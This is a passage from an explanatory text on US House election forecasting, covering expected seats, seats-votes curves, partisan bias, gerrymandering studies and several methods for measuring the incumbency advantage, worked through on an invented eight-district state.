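The total of 4.09 is close to the four seats that uniform swing predicts, because Party A's chance of losing District 4 equals its chance of winning District 5. The two methods can differ much more when the close districts all lean the same way. If a party is expected to get 51 percent in each of three districts, uniform swing predicts that it will win all three, but if its probability of winning each is 0.60, its expected total is only 1.8 seats.

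The result is also uncertain. If a party wins a district with probability *p*, the variance of that seat (the square of its standard deviation) is *p*(1 − *p*), and the variances add up when errors are independent across districts. Here they sum to 0.81, so the standard deviation is 0.9 seats. A result of three, four or five seats would not be surprising.

But district errors are rarely independent. The forecaster may also have misjudged the whole state, which shifts every district in the same direction. If Party A averages 55 percent instead of 52, its expected total rises to 5.10 seats, and if it averages 49, the total falls to 3.13. Suppose this shared error has a standard deviation of three points, on top of the four-point error in each district. The standard deviation of the seat total then grows from 0.9 to about 1.25, mostly because the added error is shared. If it were independent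 in each district, the standard deviation would be only 0.96, because errors in different districts would often offset each other.

With 435 districts, independent errors offset one another much more completely, so a national forecast that leaves out the shared error will look far too precise. In *If a Statistical Model Predicts That Common Events Should Occur Only Once*, Ebanks, Katz and King (2023) tested a standard model with independent, normally distributed errors on 10,778 congressional contests between 1954 and 2020. About one result should have fallen outside the model's 99.99 percent prediction intervals, but 61 did.

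Their own model adds a national swing common to all districts. It also uses a distribution with fatter tails than the normal, which allows for more large surprises. In 2006, for example, the Republican leader Tom DeLay resigned after being indicted, too late for his party to replace him on the ballot in his safe Texas district, and a Democrat won it by more than eight points.

Ebanks and colleagues found that the standard model's uncertainty ranges needed to be about 1.4 times as wide for a single district but about five times as wide for the median House seat. The median seat is the one in the middle when all 435 are ranked by vote share, and the party that wins it normally wins the majority. The standard model's 95 percent range missed the median seat's actual vote in 20 of 27 elections.

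### The seats-votes curve

Repeating the calculation for every possible average district vote produces the *seats-votes curve*, which shows the seat share a party can expect at each average. The table gives five points on the curve for the invented state.

| Party A's average district share | Seats under uniform swing | Expected seats with four-point errors |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 2 | 2.44 |
| 49 | 3 | 3.13 |
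| 50 | 3 | 3.43 |
| 52 | 4 | 4.09 |
| 54 | 5 | 4.78 |

*Responsiveness* is the slope of the curve, or how much a party's seat share changes when its vote share changes by one point. As Party A's average vote share rises from 46 to 54 percent, it gains 2.33 expected seats, or 29 percent of the eight seats. Dividing that 29 percent by the eight-point rise in vote share gives a responsiveness of about 3.6. Katz and colleagues found values between one and three in most of the 963 state legislative elections they examined. The invented state is more responsive because half of its districts are close.

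*Partisan bias* is the extra seat share one party would get over the other if each in turn received the same vote share. If *S*(*V*) is Party A's seat share, in percent, when its average vote share is *V*, then

Bias at *V* = *S*(*V*) − [100 − *S*(100 − *V*)]

The part in brackets is the seat share Party B would get if it received *V* percent of the vote. At 50 percent, Party A's expected total is 3.43 seats, or 42.9 percent, and Party B's share is 57.1 percent. The bias is therefore about 14 points against Party A, or just over one seat. It arises because many of Party A's votes are in Districts 1 and 2, where it wins by far more than it needs. Katz and colleagues divide the bias by two to get the seat share that would have to change hands to make the parties equal. Published figures may therefore be half what the formula above gives.

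Most of the curve is hypothetical, but sometimes the two parties receive about the same vote share in different elections, so their seat shares can be compared directly. In Wisconsin's state assembly elections, Democrats averaged about 52 percent of the district vote in 2012 and won 40 percent of the seats. In 2014, on the same map, Republicans averaged about 52 percent and won 64 percent. By the formula above, the bias was 24 points in the Republicans' favor.

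Bias can also change direction as the vote changes. On Ohio's 2025 map, Democrats would win three seats with the votes from the 2018 governor's race, while the most common result among thousands of simulated maps that followed similar rules was seven. With Herschlag and colleagues' estimates of the 2026 vote, they would win eight seats using the Senate race, where the Democrat got 52.64 percent, and ten using the governor's race, where the Democrat got 54.20 percent. The most common simulated results were eight and nine. So the map gives Democrats several fewer seats than the most common simulated result when they do poorly, and can give them one more when they do very well. A party that draws many modestly safe seats for itself risks losing several at once. In the 2026 House election, Democrats won eight of Ohio's 15 seats.

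Bias is harder to interpret where one party dominates. To calculate it at 50 percent of the vote in Massachusetts, an analyst must assume Republicans gain about 15 points in every town, a shift far outside the range of recent presidential results. *'Partisan Bias' is Like 'Cancer'* (Ramsay 2025) also warns that people use the term for several measures, which can differ on which party a map favors. On one simulated congressional map of New York, Democrats would win about five more of the 26 seats than their vote share would suggest, but three common measures show a bias toward Republicans because so many Democratic votes are concentrated in lopsided districts.

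The vote share on the curve is the average of the district percentages, so a forecaster has to allow for differences in turnout before comparing it with a statewide percentage. Katz and colleagues give the exact relationship:

Statewide share = average district share + (sum of *tᵢ* × *vᵢ*) ÷ total votes

Here *vᵢ* is the party's share in a district and *tᵢ* is the number of votes cast there minus the average number per district. In the earlier example of unequal turnout, Party A's two best districts each cast 37,500 fewer votes than the average and the others each cast 12,500 more, so the last term is −0.7.

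A forecaster who starts from a statewide poll therefore has to add 0.7 points before using the curve. Party A leads in District 4 when its average exceeds 51 percent, which takes only 50.3 percent of the statewide vote. Low turnout in its strongholds helps Party A, because it wins those seats with fewer votes.

### Expected seats on the maps drawn after 2020

Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition*, applied these methods to the whole House. For the baseline, they averaged each precinct's Democratic share in the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections and combined the precincts into the new districts. They then modeled the vote share *v* in each district as

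logit(*v*) = baseline + national swing + district error

The logit of *v* is the natural logarithm of *v* ÷ (1 − *v*), where *v* is a proportion, and the baseline is on the same scale. The logit scale keeps every prediction between 0 and 100 percent, and a given swing changes the vote share less in lopsided districts. A swing of 0.2 on this scale raises a party from 50 percent to 55, but from 90 percent to only about 91.7.

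The researchers estimated the two random terms, national swing and district error, from House elections since 1976 in which each party ran a single candidate. The national swing follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 2.9 points of vote share in a close district. The district error is typically about 4.5 points and has a fat-tailed distribution. In Georgia's 12th District, where the Republican baseline was 56.1 percent, the model gives Republicans an 83 percent chance of winning. If the country swings five points toward the Democrats, that chance falls to 59 percent.

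Adding up a party's probabilities of winning each district gives its expected seats on a map. To separate the effect of gerrymandering from that of geography, Kenny and colleagues did the same for 5,000 simulated maps in each state with more than one district. The computer program that drew these maps followed each state's legal rules and was not designed to help either party.

If Democrats won exactly half the national vote, they would expect about 210 of the 435 seats on the actual maps. To expect half the seats, they would need 51.1 percent of the vote on the actual maps and 50.9 percent on the simulated ones, so most of their disadvantage came from where voters live and from the rules for drawing districts. Gerrymandering was common, but the two parties' efforts largely offset each other, leaving Republicans with a net gain of about 2.3 seats.

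Gerrymandering had a larger effect on responsiveness. An extra point of the national vote gained a party 7.8 seats on the actual maps and 9.2 on the simulated ones. The actual maps had 34 districts with a baseline between 47.5 and 52.5 percent, compared with 50 on a typical simulated map. A party that draws the lines usually tries to make its own seats safer, so fewer seats change hands when voters change their minds.

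The figure of 2.3 seats assumes a national Democratic vote of about 51.5 percent, the average of the two presidential elections. Jasny, Simko and colleagues (2025) used the same model in *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* but assumed an even national vote, and the net Republican gain from gerrymandering fell to 0.1 seats. They estimated a total Republican advantage of about ten seats on the maps drawn after 2020, nearly all of it from geography, down from 16 seats on the maps drawn after 2010.

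Redistricting in 2025 and 2026 made some of these numbers out of date. According to Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026), Democrats had needed to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 3.1 points to win a majority, but by June 2026 they needed to beat them by 4.9. Since Harris lost nationally by about 1.5 points, they needed to win the national vote by about 3.4 points, with roughly 51.7 percent of the vote. The scenarios Axios published in September also imply low responsiveness. Democrats would gain 31 seats from a ten-point shift in margin, which is five points of vote share, or about six seats per point. That isn't strictly comparable with the 7.8 seats above, because Axios didn't allow for errors in individual districts.

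Kenny and colleagues checked their model against 255 House races from 2018, and the number of Democratic wins fell well within the predicted range. This was a fairly easy test, because the size of the model's errors had been estimated partly from the 2018 results. The model is designed to compare maps over a decade of elections, so it leaves out who is running. It gives Republicans the same 83 percent chance in Georgia's 12th whether their incumbent runs again or retires.

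## Measuring how many votes incumbency is worth

A forecaster who starts from a statewide baseline has to decide how much to add when a House member is running again. The *incumbency advantage* is the vote share a party gains in a district because its sitting member runs there instead of a new candidate. Researchers can't observe it directly, because each election takes place either with the member on the ballot or without, so they have to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Their estimates of the advantage range from about eight points of vote share to about one. Much of that range reflects a real decline since the 1980s, but some comes from differences in method.

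### Why winning records mislead

In 2024, 97 percent of the House incumbents who reached the general election won, according to FairVote's *18 Months from Election Day 2026*. But FairVote, which campaigns for ranked choice voting and proportional representation, estimates that incumbency added only 1.1 points to their vote share. Both figures can be right because most members represent districts their party would win anyway. The average margin in that year's House races was 27 points, and only 37 races had a margin under five points.

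In District 1 of the invented state, a typical Party A candidate would receive 69 percent. If the sitting member receives 72 percent, she wins by 44 points, but her vote share is only three points above the baseline. Those three points may not all come from holding office. Every member has won at least one election, and people who win elections tend to be better candidates than people who lose them. If she would have received 71 percent as a newcomer, incumbency added only one point.

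Erikson and Titiunik (2015), in *Using Regression Discontinuity to Uncover the Personal Incumbency Advantage*, define the personal advantage as the difference between an incumbent's vote share and what a non-incumbent of the same party and equal quality would have received in the same election. In District 1 that would be one point. The definition excludes votes the member gains through talent, including those gained because that talent keeps strong opponents from running. It also excludes anything the party gains from having held the seat, such as a campaign organization that a retiring member passes on to the next candidate.

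### First re-elections and retirements

The oldest methods compare results in the same seat from one election to the next. The *sophomore surge* is the average gain in vote share when new members first run for re-election, after subtracting the national swing. If a candidate wins an open seat with 52 percent of the vote and gets 58 percent two years later, while her party gains two points nationally, her surge is four points.

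Comparing a candidate's vote share in her first win with her share when she is first re-elected tends to understate the value of incumbency. Candidates who win for the first time have often had some luck, such as an opponent's blunder, that usually doesn't repeat. Suppose a candidate first wins with 52% of the vote and is re-elected with 56%. If two of her original 52 points came from luck, her starting point was 50, and incumbency gained her six points instead of four.

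The *retirement slump* is the average drop in a party's vote share when its member leaves, again after allowing for the swing. If the same member wins her last race with 60 percent and Party A's next candidate receives 53 percent in a year with no swing, the slump is seven points. This figure may overstate the value of incumbency. Myers, Silfa and colleagues explain in *Do Incumbents Still Enjoy a Financial Advantage?* (2025) that departing members are probably better candidates than their replacements, so the party loses a talented politician as well as an incumbent. Members may also retire because their district is turning against them, in which case the slump includes votes the party would have lost anyway.

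The loss of a talented candidate is a source of error for a scholar who wants to isolate the effect of holding office. A forecaster may want to include that loss, because when a popular member retires, her party loses her personal appeal as well as the advantage of incumbency.

Many researchers average the two measures and call the result the "slurge," which is 5.5 points in the example. Myers and colleagues report a general view that the surge underestimates the value of incumbency by more than the slump overestimates it, so the average is probably still a little low.

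### The Gelman-King regression

In 1990 the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Gary King proposed a method meant to avoid these biases. It uses a regression, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from several others:

*v* = *a* + *b* × *u* + *c* × *P* + *ψ* × *I* + error

- *v* is the Democratic vote share in a district at the current election.
- *u* is the Democratic share there at the previous election, which stands for the district's usual party support.
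- *P* shows which party holds the seat: 1 for the Democrats and −1 for the Republicans.
- *I* shows whether an incumbent is running: 1 for a Democratic incumbent, −1 for a Republican one and 0 for an open seat.
- *a* sets the general level for the year. Because researchers run the regression separately for each election, it absorbs the national swing.
- *ψ* (the Greek letter psi) is the incumbency advantage, in points of vote share.

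*P* equals *I* except in open seats, where *P* is still 1 or −1 but *I* is 0. Including both lets the regression compare districts that have the same previous vote and are held by the same party, but differ in whether the sitting member is running.

Suppose Democrats hold two districts and won 58 percent in each in the last election, and the regression gives *a* = 5, *b* = 0.85, *c* = 1 and *ψ* = 4. The predicted Democratic share is 5 + 49.3 + 1 + 4 = 59.3 percent where the member runs again and 55.3 percent where she retires, a difference of *ψ*, or 4 points.

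The method requires a previous result from the same district, so it can't be used in the first election after redistricting. Jacobson's *It's Nothing Personal* (2015) solves this by replacing the previous House vote with the district's presidential vote. He also sets *P* to zero for new districts that neither party holds. His version measures how much better incumbents do than open-seat candidates in districts with the same presidential vote, which is close to what a forecaster who starts from the presidential vote needs to know. Over time, the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.88.

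Neither version fully solves the problem of retirements. If members leave when they expect a hard race, their party will do badly in open seats for reasons unrelated to the missing incumbent, and *ψ* will be too large. Myers and colleagues add that the original method can use only districts that both parties contested twice in a row, and that the districts it compares may differ in political trends or challenger strength.

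### Bare winners and bare losers

The economist David Lee proposed a different comparison in 2008. Districts where the Democrat received 50.1 percent are probably much like those where the Democrat received 49.9 percent, since small accidents could have reversed either result. But the first group now has Democratic incumbents and the second has Republican ones. If Democrats do much better in the first group at the next election, the likely reason is that they won the last one. Statisticians call this a *regression discontinuity design*, because they look for a jump in the party's next vote at the point where its last vote crosses 50 percent.

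Erikson and Titiunik studied House seats outside the South and the border states between 1968 and 2008. Where Democrats had barely won an open seat, their share of the total vote at the next election was 15.1 points higher than where they had barely lost one. This gap is about twice what the older methods usually find, and Erikson and Titiunik argue that it is so large because the comparison counts the personal advantage twice.

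They write the Democratic share at the next election as

*v* = *Par* + *θ* × *I* + (*D* − *R*) + error

*Par* is the district baseline for that year. *θ* (theta) is what a member gains directly from holding office, and *I* has the same values as in the Gelman-King equation. *D* and *R* are the qualities of the Democratic and Republican candidates compared with the average open-seat candidate. In a very close open-seat race, both candidates should be of about average quality. The winner still has that quality two years later, but incumbency may discourage strong opponents and leave her facing a weaker one. Call the votes she gains from this *σ* (sigma). Then

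Democrats barely won: *v* = *Par* + *θ* + *σ*

Democrats barely lost: *v* = *Par* − *θ* − *σ*

Difference = 2 × (*θ* + *σ*)

If the baseline is 50 percent and incumbency is worth seven points of vote share, Democrats will receive 57 percent where they hold the seat and 43 percent where a Republican does. That 14-point gap is twice the incumbency advantage. Halving the measured gap of 15.1 points therefore gives a personal advantage of 7.6 points, with a 95 percent range from 4.9 to 11.1. A simpler regression on the same 399 races gave between 6.8 and 7.9.

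The undivided 15-point gap is the right estimate of how much better Democrats would do with their own incumbent than with a Republican one. It is twice as large as the effect of a member's decision to run rather than retire.

Erikson and Titiunik used only open seats because an incumbent who nearly loses is probably a weak candidate facing a strong one, so the assumption of average quality fails. Starting from open seats also avoids another problem. Other researchers have objected that the outcomes of close House races aren't random, since incumbents won more of them between 1946 and 2010 than chance would predict. But the method covers only close districts, and this application covers only members seeking their second term. The result also assumes that a party gains nothing from having held a seat after its member leaves. If it does gain something, the 7.6 points include that gain.

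### Old voters and new voters

In *Old Voters, New Voters, and the Personal Vote* (2000), Stephen Ansolabehere, James Snyder and Charles Stewart held the candidates constant by using redistricting, which usually leaves a member with some voters she already represented and some she didn't. Both groups choose between the same two candidates on the same day. If the member does better among her old voters, after allowing for each group's party leanings, the difference measures her *personal vote*, the support she has earned by representing people.

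Suppose a Party A member receives 52 percent in both the old and new parts of her redrawn district. The baseline is 46 percent in the old part and 50 percent in the new part, so she ran six points ahead of it among her old voters and two points ahead among her new ones. The four-point difference is her personal vote. The two points she gained in both parts may come from her talent, her money or a weak opponent, since all of these can influence both groups.

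The comparison therefore measures only part of the incumbency advantage. It also depends on accurate baselines, because mapmakers don't choose at random which voters to move. A legislature trying to protect a member may add neighborhoods that like her for reasons the presidential vote doesn't capture. New voters may already know her from local television, which would make the personal vote look too small. Their former member may also have been popular, and if that member belonged to the other party, some of them may still be used to voting for that party.

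### Money

Incumbents usually raise more money than their challengers, partly because they run where their party has more donors. Myers and colleagues remove this effect by comparing the contributions, rather than the votes, of candidates who barely won and candidates who barely lost. Their data cover more than 86,000 general elections, including races for Congress from 1980 to 2022.

Up to 2010, barely winning a seat in Congress raised a party's share of contributions at the next election by 24.4 percentage points. After 2010, the effect was about nine points smaller. The table gives the figures for Congress by type of donor, as shares of contributions rather than votes. Like the 15.1 points above, they compare having an incumbent with facing one.

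| Source of money | Effect of winning, up to 2010 | Effect of winning, after 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| All contributions | 24.4 | 15.4 |
| Individual donors | 13.9 | 2.7 |
| Corporate political action committees | 49.4 | 64.6 |

Individual donors now barely favor incumbents. Across all the offices studied, incumbency's effect on donations from people giving less than $200 fell from about 18 points to three. Many of these donors give online, and other research has found them more partisan than larger donors. People who made at least ten donations still favored incumbents nearly as much as before. Companies' political committees also continued to favor incumbents, probably because they want access to lawmakers of either party.

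The number of votes the money brings is harder to estimate. Donors prefer candidates they expect to win, so a member's fundraising is partly a result of her strength. A large campaign fund may also discourage opponents, in which case its effect would show up as a weaker challenger. Myers and colleagues don't estimate the effect of contributions on votes. Adding a separate bonus for an incumbent's money to a forecast would count it twice, because the incumbency advantage already includes it.

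### Weaker opponents

Ambitious politicians often wait for an open seat instead of challenging an incumbent. In the 1990s, two influential studies concluded that this explained much of the incumbency advantage. Gary Cox and Jonathan Katz attributed most of its growth up to 1980 to the low quality of challengers. Steven Levitt and Catherine Wolfram attributed nearly all of its growth since the 1960s to the same cause.

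Hall and Snyder (2013), in *How Much of the Incumbency Advantage is Due to Scare-Off?*, tested this with close House races from 1948 to 2010. They counted candidates as experienced if they had held elected office, such as state legislator or mayor. In races where the winner received between 50 and 52 percent of the vote, 50.1 percent of the losing parties had run an experienced candidate. At the next election, when those parties usually faced a new or returning incumbent, 49.9 percent did. The proportion rose slightly in open seats.

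A more careful estimate, using all races where the winner received up to 55 percent, gave the winning party an extra 12-percentage-point advantage in experience at the next election, a difference that chance alone could have produced. Hall and Snyder then assumed that experience is worth half as much as incumbency, roughly in line with earlier research. Barely winning raised a party's probability of winning the next election by 41 percentage points, so experience would raise it by about 20. The 12-point difference in experience would then add about 2.5 points to the probability of winning, or 6 percent of the 41-point advantage. Even the highest plausible difference in experience would account for only about 16 percent of it. A similar calculation put the effect on vote share at less than one percentage point.

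Incumbents face many weak challengers, but Hall and Snyder argue that the district's partisan lean is often a bigger reason for this than the incumbent's presence. A capable Republican has little reason to run in a heavily Democratic district whether or not the Democratic member retires, and few Republicans there have held local office. Simply comparing incumbents' races with open-seat races mixes the effects of incumbency and partisan lean, because incumbents' districts are safer on average.

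The older studies could still be right about safe seats, where Hall and Snyder's method doesn't apply. Prior office is also a crude measure of quality, since a wealthy, well-known newcomer counts as a weak candidate. But a forecaster cares most about close districts, and there the evidence suggests that discouraging strong opponents accounts for a small part of the incumbency advantage. In the earlier equation, *σ* is probably much smaller than *θ*.

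### The rise and fall of the advantage

Jacobson calculated the slurge, the original Gelman-King estimate and his own version of that estimate for House elections between 1952 and 2014. All three rose steeply from the 1950s through the 1980s and then fell unevenly. By 2014 the estimates of the incumbency advantage ranged from 3.0 to 3.7 points of vote share.

He links both the rise and the fall to party loyalty. An incumbent can run ahead of her party only if some people who usually vote against it vote for her. If 45 percent of a district's voters usually support the other party, winning over one in nine of them adds five points to her vote share, while winning over one in 45 adds one point.

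Surveys show that voting for the other party's House candidate became common and then rare again. In 1956, 90 percent of party supporters voted for their own party's House candidate. That share had fallen 16 percentage points by 1980 but was back at 90 percent by 2012. The share of voters who supported their own party for president but the other party's incumbent for the House was about 5 percent in 1956, always above 14 percent from 1972 to 1992, and 6 percent in 2012.

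Jacobson also followed members who had captured seats in districts that leaned toward the other party. Of 29 such Democrats elected in 1974, more than 80 percent were still in office after the 1978 election and nearly two-thirds after 1980. Of the 17 elected in 2008, 16 ran again in 2010 and all lost. A larger national swing doesn't explain the difference, because the Democrats' national vote share fell by similar amounts in the two periods, 7.3 points between 1974 and 1980 and 7.5 points between 2006 and 2010.

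Voters may have begun to follow national parties because incumbents mattered less to them, or incumbents may have mattered less because voters had become more partisan. Jacobson favors the second explanation because straight-ticket voting also increased in races for other offices. The timing fits but doesn't rule out other causes.

One alternative explanation is the ban on *earmarks*, the spending that members of Congress direct to projects in their own districts. In *Shifts in Incumbency Advantage in the US House*, written for FairVote after the 2016 election, Landsman suggests that the ban contributed to the decline after 2010. But Congress brought earmarks back in 2021, and FairVote's estimate of the advantage in 2024 was still its lowest on record. The advantage had also begun to fall long before the ban.

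Myers and colleagues found a similar decline with the bare-winner method. For Congress, the effect of winning on the party's next vote share was 11.0 points up to 2010 and 4.5 points afterward. Halving these figures gives the advantage to a single incumbent, roughly 5.5 points of vote share before and 2.3 after. For statewide executive offices, the effect of winning fell from 10.2 points to almost nothing. An incumbent treasurer or attorney general should therefore distort a statewide result used as a baseline less than before, although individual officeholders can still be very popular.

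### The newest estimates

FairVote estimates the incumbency advantage by comparing each incumbent's vote share with the district's presidential vote, adjusted for the national result. Its estimate was almost eight points in 2000, and Landsman reports that it never fell below five between 1996 and 2008. It dropped to 2.55 in 2014 and rose to 3.2 in 2016. FairVote's *U.S. House results can be predicted with 98% accuracy* gives 1.1 points for 2024, the lowest since the series began in 1996. These figures are in vote share, so 1.1 points equals 2.2 points of margin.

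A national average like this can hide large differences between the parties. In 2014, a good year for Republicans, their incumbents had an advantage of 4.5 points by FairVote's measure, while Democratic incumbents had less than one. In 2016 the figures were 3.8 and 2.8. Holding office can't have become so much more valuable to one party, so each party's figure probably includes some of the national swing. Averaging the two figures mostly cancels out the swing when the parties have similar numbers of incumbents.

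Part of the decline also comes from changes in who holds which seats. Members find it easiest to run ahead of their party's presidential candidate where that candidate is unpopular. Few members now represent such districts, so the average can fall even if those who do are as good as their predecessors at winning over the other party's voters. For these members, an estimate of 1.1 points may be too low.

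Noah Rudnick found a small incumbency advantage in a 2018 analysis for the University of Virginia's Center for Politics. He compared House candidates with the presidential or gubernatorial candidates on the same ballot in 175 districts. By this measure, incumbents did better than open-seat candidates by just over one point of vote share (about two points of margin) in 2014 and by 1.7 points (about three points of margin) in 2016.

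His method probably made the advantage look smaller than it was, because he measured each result against the district's own average over three elections. Suppose incumbency is worth three points, and a district has an incumbent in two of the elections and an open seat in the third. The incumbents will finish one point above the district's average, and the open-seat candidate will finish two points below it. In districts where incumbents ran all three times, they will finish at the average. When he compares the open seats with all the incumbents, the gap will be only a little over two points.

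The table puts the main estimates on the same scale.

| Elections | Source | Comparison | Advantage in points of vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–2008 | Erikson and Titiunik | Bare winners and losers of northern open seats, halved | 7.6 |
| 2000 | Landsman | House and presidential votes | Almost 8 |
| 2014 | Jacobson | Slurge and two regressions | 3.0–3.7 |
| 2014 | Landsman | House and presidential votes | 2.55 |
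| 2014 | Center for Politics | Incumbents and open seats, against the top of the ticket | Just over 1 |
| After 2010, to 2022 | Myers and colleagues | Bare winners and losers for Congress, halved | About 2.3 |
| 2024 | FairVote | House and presidential votes | 1.1 |

For 2014 alone, estimates of the incumbency advantage range from about one point of vote share to nearly four. The exact figure for any year is therefore less reliable than the decline, which appears whenever researchers apply one method over a long period. A forecaster who uses one to three points would be within the range of recent evidence, but the seven or eight points of earlier decades would be far too high.

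Researchers also disagree about whether the advantage grows with time in office. The forecasting site FiftyPlusOne assumed in its 2026 model that first-term members have half the advantage of other incumbents, because they haven't built a full personal following. Rudnick found that the advantage doesn't grow with additional terms and even declines after the fourth. Erikson and Titiunik's estimate of 7.6 points was based entirely on members seeking a second term, so in earlier decades at least, members had a large advantage by their first re-election race. Halving the advantage for new members seems hard to justify on this evidence.

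FiftyPlusOne put the general incumbency advantage in 2026 at "a few points" of vote share, less than in the past, and allowed it to change from election to election. FairVote's *Monopoly Politics 2026* (2025) added 1.1 points for every incumbent seeking re-election. In Alabama's 2nd District, for example, it expected a typical Democrat to receive 55.0 percent in an evenly divided year and a typical Democratic incumbent to receive 56.1 percent. FairVote chose the 1.1-point advantage 18 months before the election, based on the decline in earlier elections, so it is an assumption about 2026 rather than a measurement.

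Measuring the advantage from the 2026 results will be difficult because the swing was so large. The average shift of 14.8 points of margin equals 7.4 points of vote share, almost seven times FairVote's estimate of the advantage. A Democratic member who rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 62 percent in 2026 gained slightly less than average, so she had no surge. The swing was also uneven. Heavily Hispanic districts moved the most, while Inside Elections, as quoted by Political Wire, found some of the weakest Democratic results in districts with large Jewish populations. Unless researchers allow for such differences, they could easily mistake a change among one group of voters for the effect of a strong or weak incumbent.

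## How incumbency changes the number of seats a party wins

The effect of incumbency on a party's seat total depends mainly on which party's members hold the close districts. Two extra points of vote share can decide an evenly divided district, but they hardly matter to a member who would win by 30 points anyway. The party whose incumbents hold the close districts should therefore win more seats than the statewide vote predicts, and the other party should win fewer.

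A forecaster can include incumbency by adjusting each district's expected share before calculating the probability of winning:

Expected share = district baseline + swing + *ψ* × *I*

As in the Gelman-King regression, *ψ* is the incumbency advantage. *I* is 1 where a Party A incumbent is running, −1 where a Party B incumbent is running and 0 in an open seat. If district errors have a standard deviation of four points, an extra point of vote share raises a party's probability of winning by about 0.10 in a district where it is expected to get 50 percent of the vote, but by less than 0.01 where it is expected to get 60 percent.

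### Who holds the close districts

Suppose Party A's typical candidates would average 52 percent of the vote in the invented state, and incumbency adds two points to a candidate's vote share. The table gives Party A's probability of winning each district with no incumbents and with three sets of incumbents.

| District | Share with no incumbent | All seats open | A holds 1–4, B holds 5–8 | A holds 1–3, B holds 4–8 | A holds 1–6, B holds 7–8 |
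|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 51 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 49 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 47 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 42 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Expected seats | | 4.09 | 4.05 | 3.67 | 4.71 |
| Districts where A leads | | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

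The totals come from unrounded probabilities, so a column may not add up exactly.

If each party holds the districts where it leads, incumbency barely changes each party's expected total. Party A gains about 0.27 expected seats from its incumbents in Districts 3 and 4, and Party B gains about 0.31 from its incumbents in Districts 5, 6 and 7.

If Party B also holds District 4, where a typical Party A candidate would get 51 percent, running against an incumbent lowers Party A's share to 49 percent. Party A then leads in only three districts, and its expected total is 3.67 seats. If Party A instead holds the first six districts, perhaps because it won Districts 5 and 6 in an unusually good year, it leads in five and its expected total is 4.71 seats.

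Uncertainty about the size of the incumbency advantage matters more when one party holds most of the close seats. If Party A holds six districts, raising the advantage from two points to four would increase its expected total from 4.71 seats to about 5.2. If each party holds the districts it leads in, the same change would lower Party A's expected total only from 4.05 to 4.02.

The two parties' gains from incumbency also partly offset each other nationally. After the 2016 election, Landsman estimated that if no House incumbents ran, a significant number of races would have a different winner, but Democrats would gain only eight seats overall.

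### Effects on responsiveness and bias

Incumbency can also flatten the seats-votes curve, because incumbents can survive swings that would otherwise defeat them. With every seat open, Party A gains 2.33 expected seats in the invented state when its average vote rises from 46 to 54 percent. It gains only 1.79 from the same rise if each party has incumbents in the districts where it leads when Party A's average vote is 52 percent. Responsiveness falls from about 3.6 to 2.8.

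Political scientists had suspected something like this as the incumbency advantage in the House grew after the 1950s. King and Gelman (1991), in *Systemic Consequences of Incumbency Advantage in the U.S. House*, tested the idea on about forty years of elections, up to the mid-1980s. They modeled the vote in each district and used the results to estimate the seats-votes curve, which let them separate lasting changes from the quirks of individual elections. They then removed the incumbency advantage and the existing pattern of incumbents and challengers from the model to estimate how the system would have behaved without them.

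Responsiveness had fallen substantially, and even more outside the South, but the growth of the incumbency advantage explained less than a third of the decline. King and Gelman attributed the rest to an unknown factor. One possibility is that district results became harder to predict. With no incumbents running in the invented state, increasing the error in each district from four points to eight means the same rise in the vote gains the party 1.85 seats instead of 2.33.

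Incumbency had a much larger effect on partisan bias. King and Gelman found a severe bias toward Republicans in the 1940s and 1950s, which gradually became a moderate bias toward Democrats by the mid-1980s. Changes in the incumbency advantage explained almost all of this shift. Without incumbency, the system would have favored Republicans throughout.

Incumbents can hide a bias, as the invented state shows. With every seat open and an average vote of 50 percent, Party A expects 42.9 percent of the seats, a bias of about 14 points against it. Now suppose Party A has incumbents in the first six districts, and they raise its average vote by one point on balance. The party then averages 50 percent when typical candidates would average 49. At that level it expects 46.8 percent of the seats, and the bias against it is about 6.5 points. More than half of the bias has disappeared with the same district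 lines and voters, but it would return if all the incumbents retired.

Democrats controlled the House for almost all of the period King and Gelman studied, so they usually had more incumbents. As the incumbency advantage grew, it would have helped them most in districts that leaned slightly Republican.

Cox and Katz (1999), in *The Reapportionment Revolution and Bias in U.S. Congressional Elections*, reached a different conclusion about part of this history. Outside the South, a long-standing Republican bias of about 6 percent disappeared around 1966, soon after the Supreme Court began requiring states to redraw unequal districts. They argue that changes in northern districting plans fully explain this. The timing helps somewhat in choosing between the explanations, because a sudden change in the mid-1960s would suggest new maps, while a gradual change over several decades would suggest an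 advantage that grew slowly.

In *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* (2024), Danny Ebanks, Katz and King apply their model, described earlier, to House elections since 1954. They find that the system was roughly fair to both parties in the 1950s, and that a bias toward Democrats then grew until it was worth as much as 8 percent of House seats in the early 1990s. They suggest that gerrymandering by Democratic state legislatures may have caused the increase. The three studies agree that the system moved toward the Democrats after the 1950s, but they disagree about how biased it was at the start and why it moved. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a bias in recent results comes from the map alone, but can run the same calculation with every seat open to see how much of the bias depends on the current incumbents.

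### Putting incumbents into a forecast

*A Unified Method of Evaluating Electoral Systems and Redistricting Plans* (Gelman and King 1994) presents a single method for estimating district votes, seats-votes curves, bias and responsiveness. The first step is a regression much like their 1990 one, with an added variable for whether both parties have a candidate. The analyst then sets the incumbency variable to suit the question, using the candidates actually running to forecast an election, or zero in every district to simulate one with only open seats.

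The next step is to add random errors to the predicted shares many times and count how many seats each party wins in each simulated election. The average count is the expected number of seats, and the spread of the counts shows how uncertain the prediction is.

The method divides the error in each district into a part that would stay the same if the election were held again and a part that would change. This matters when an analyst asks how a past election would have turned out with different incumbents. If a district was five points more Democratic than the regression predicted, that gap should remain in the imagined election if lasting local loyalty caused it, but not if a last-minute scandal did.

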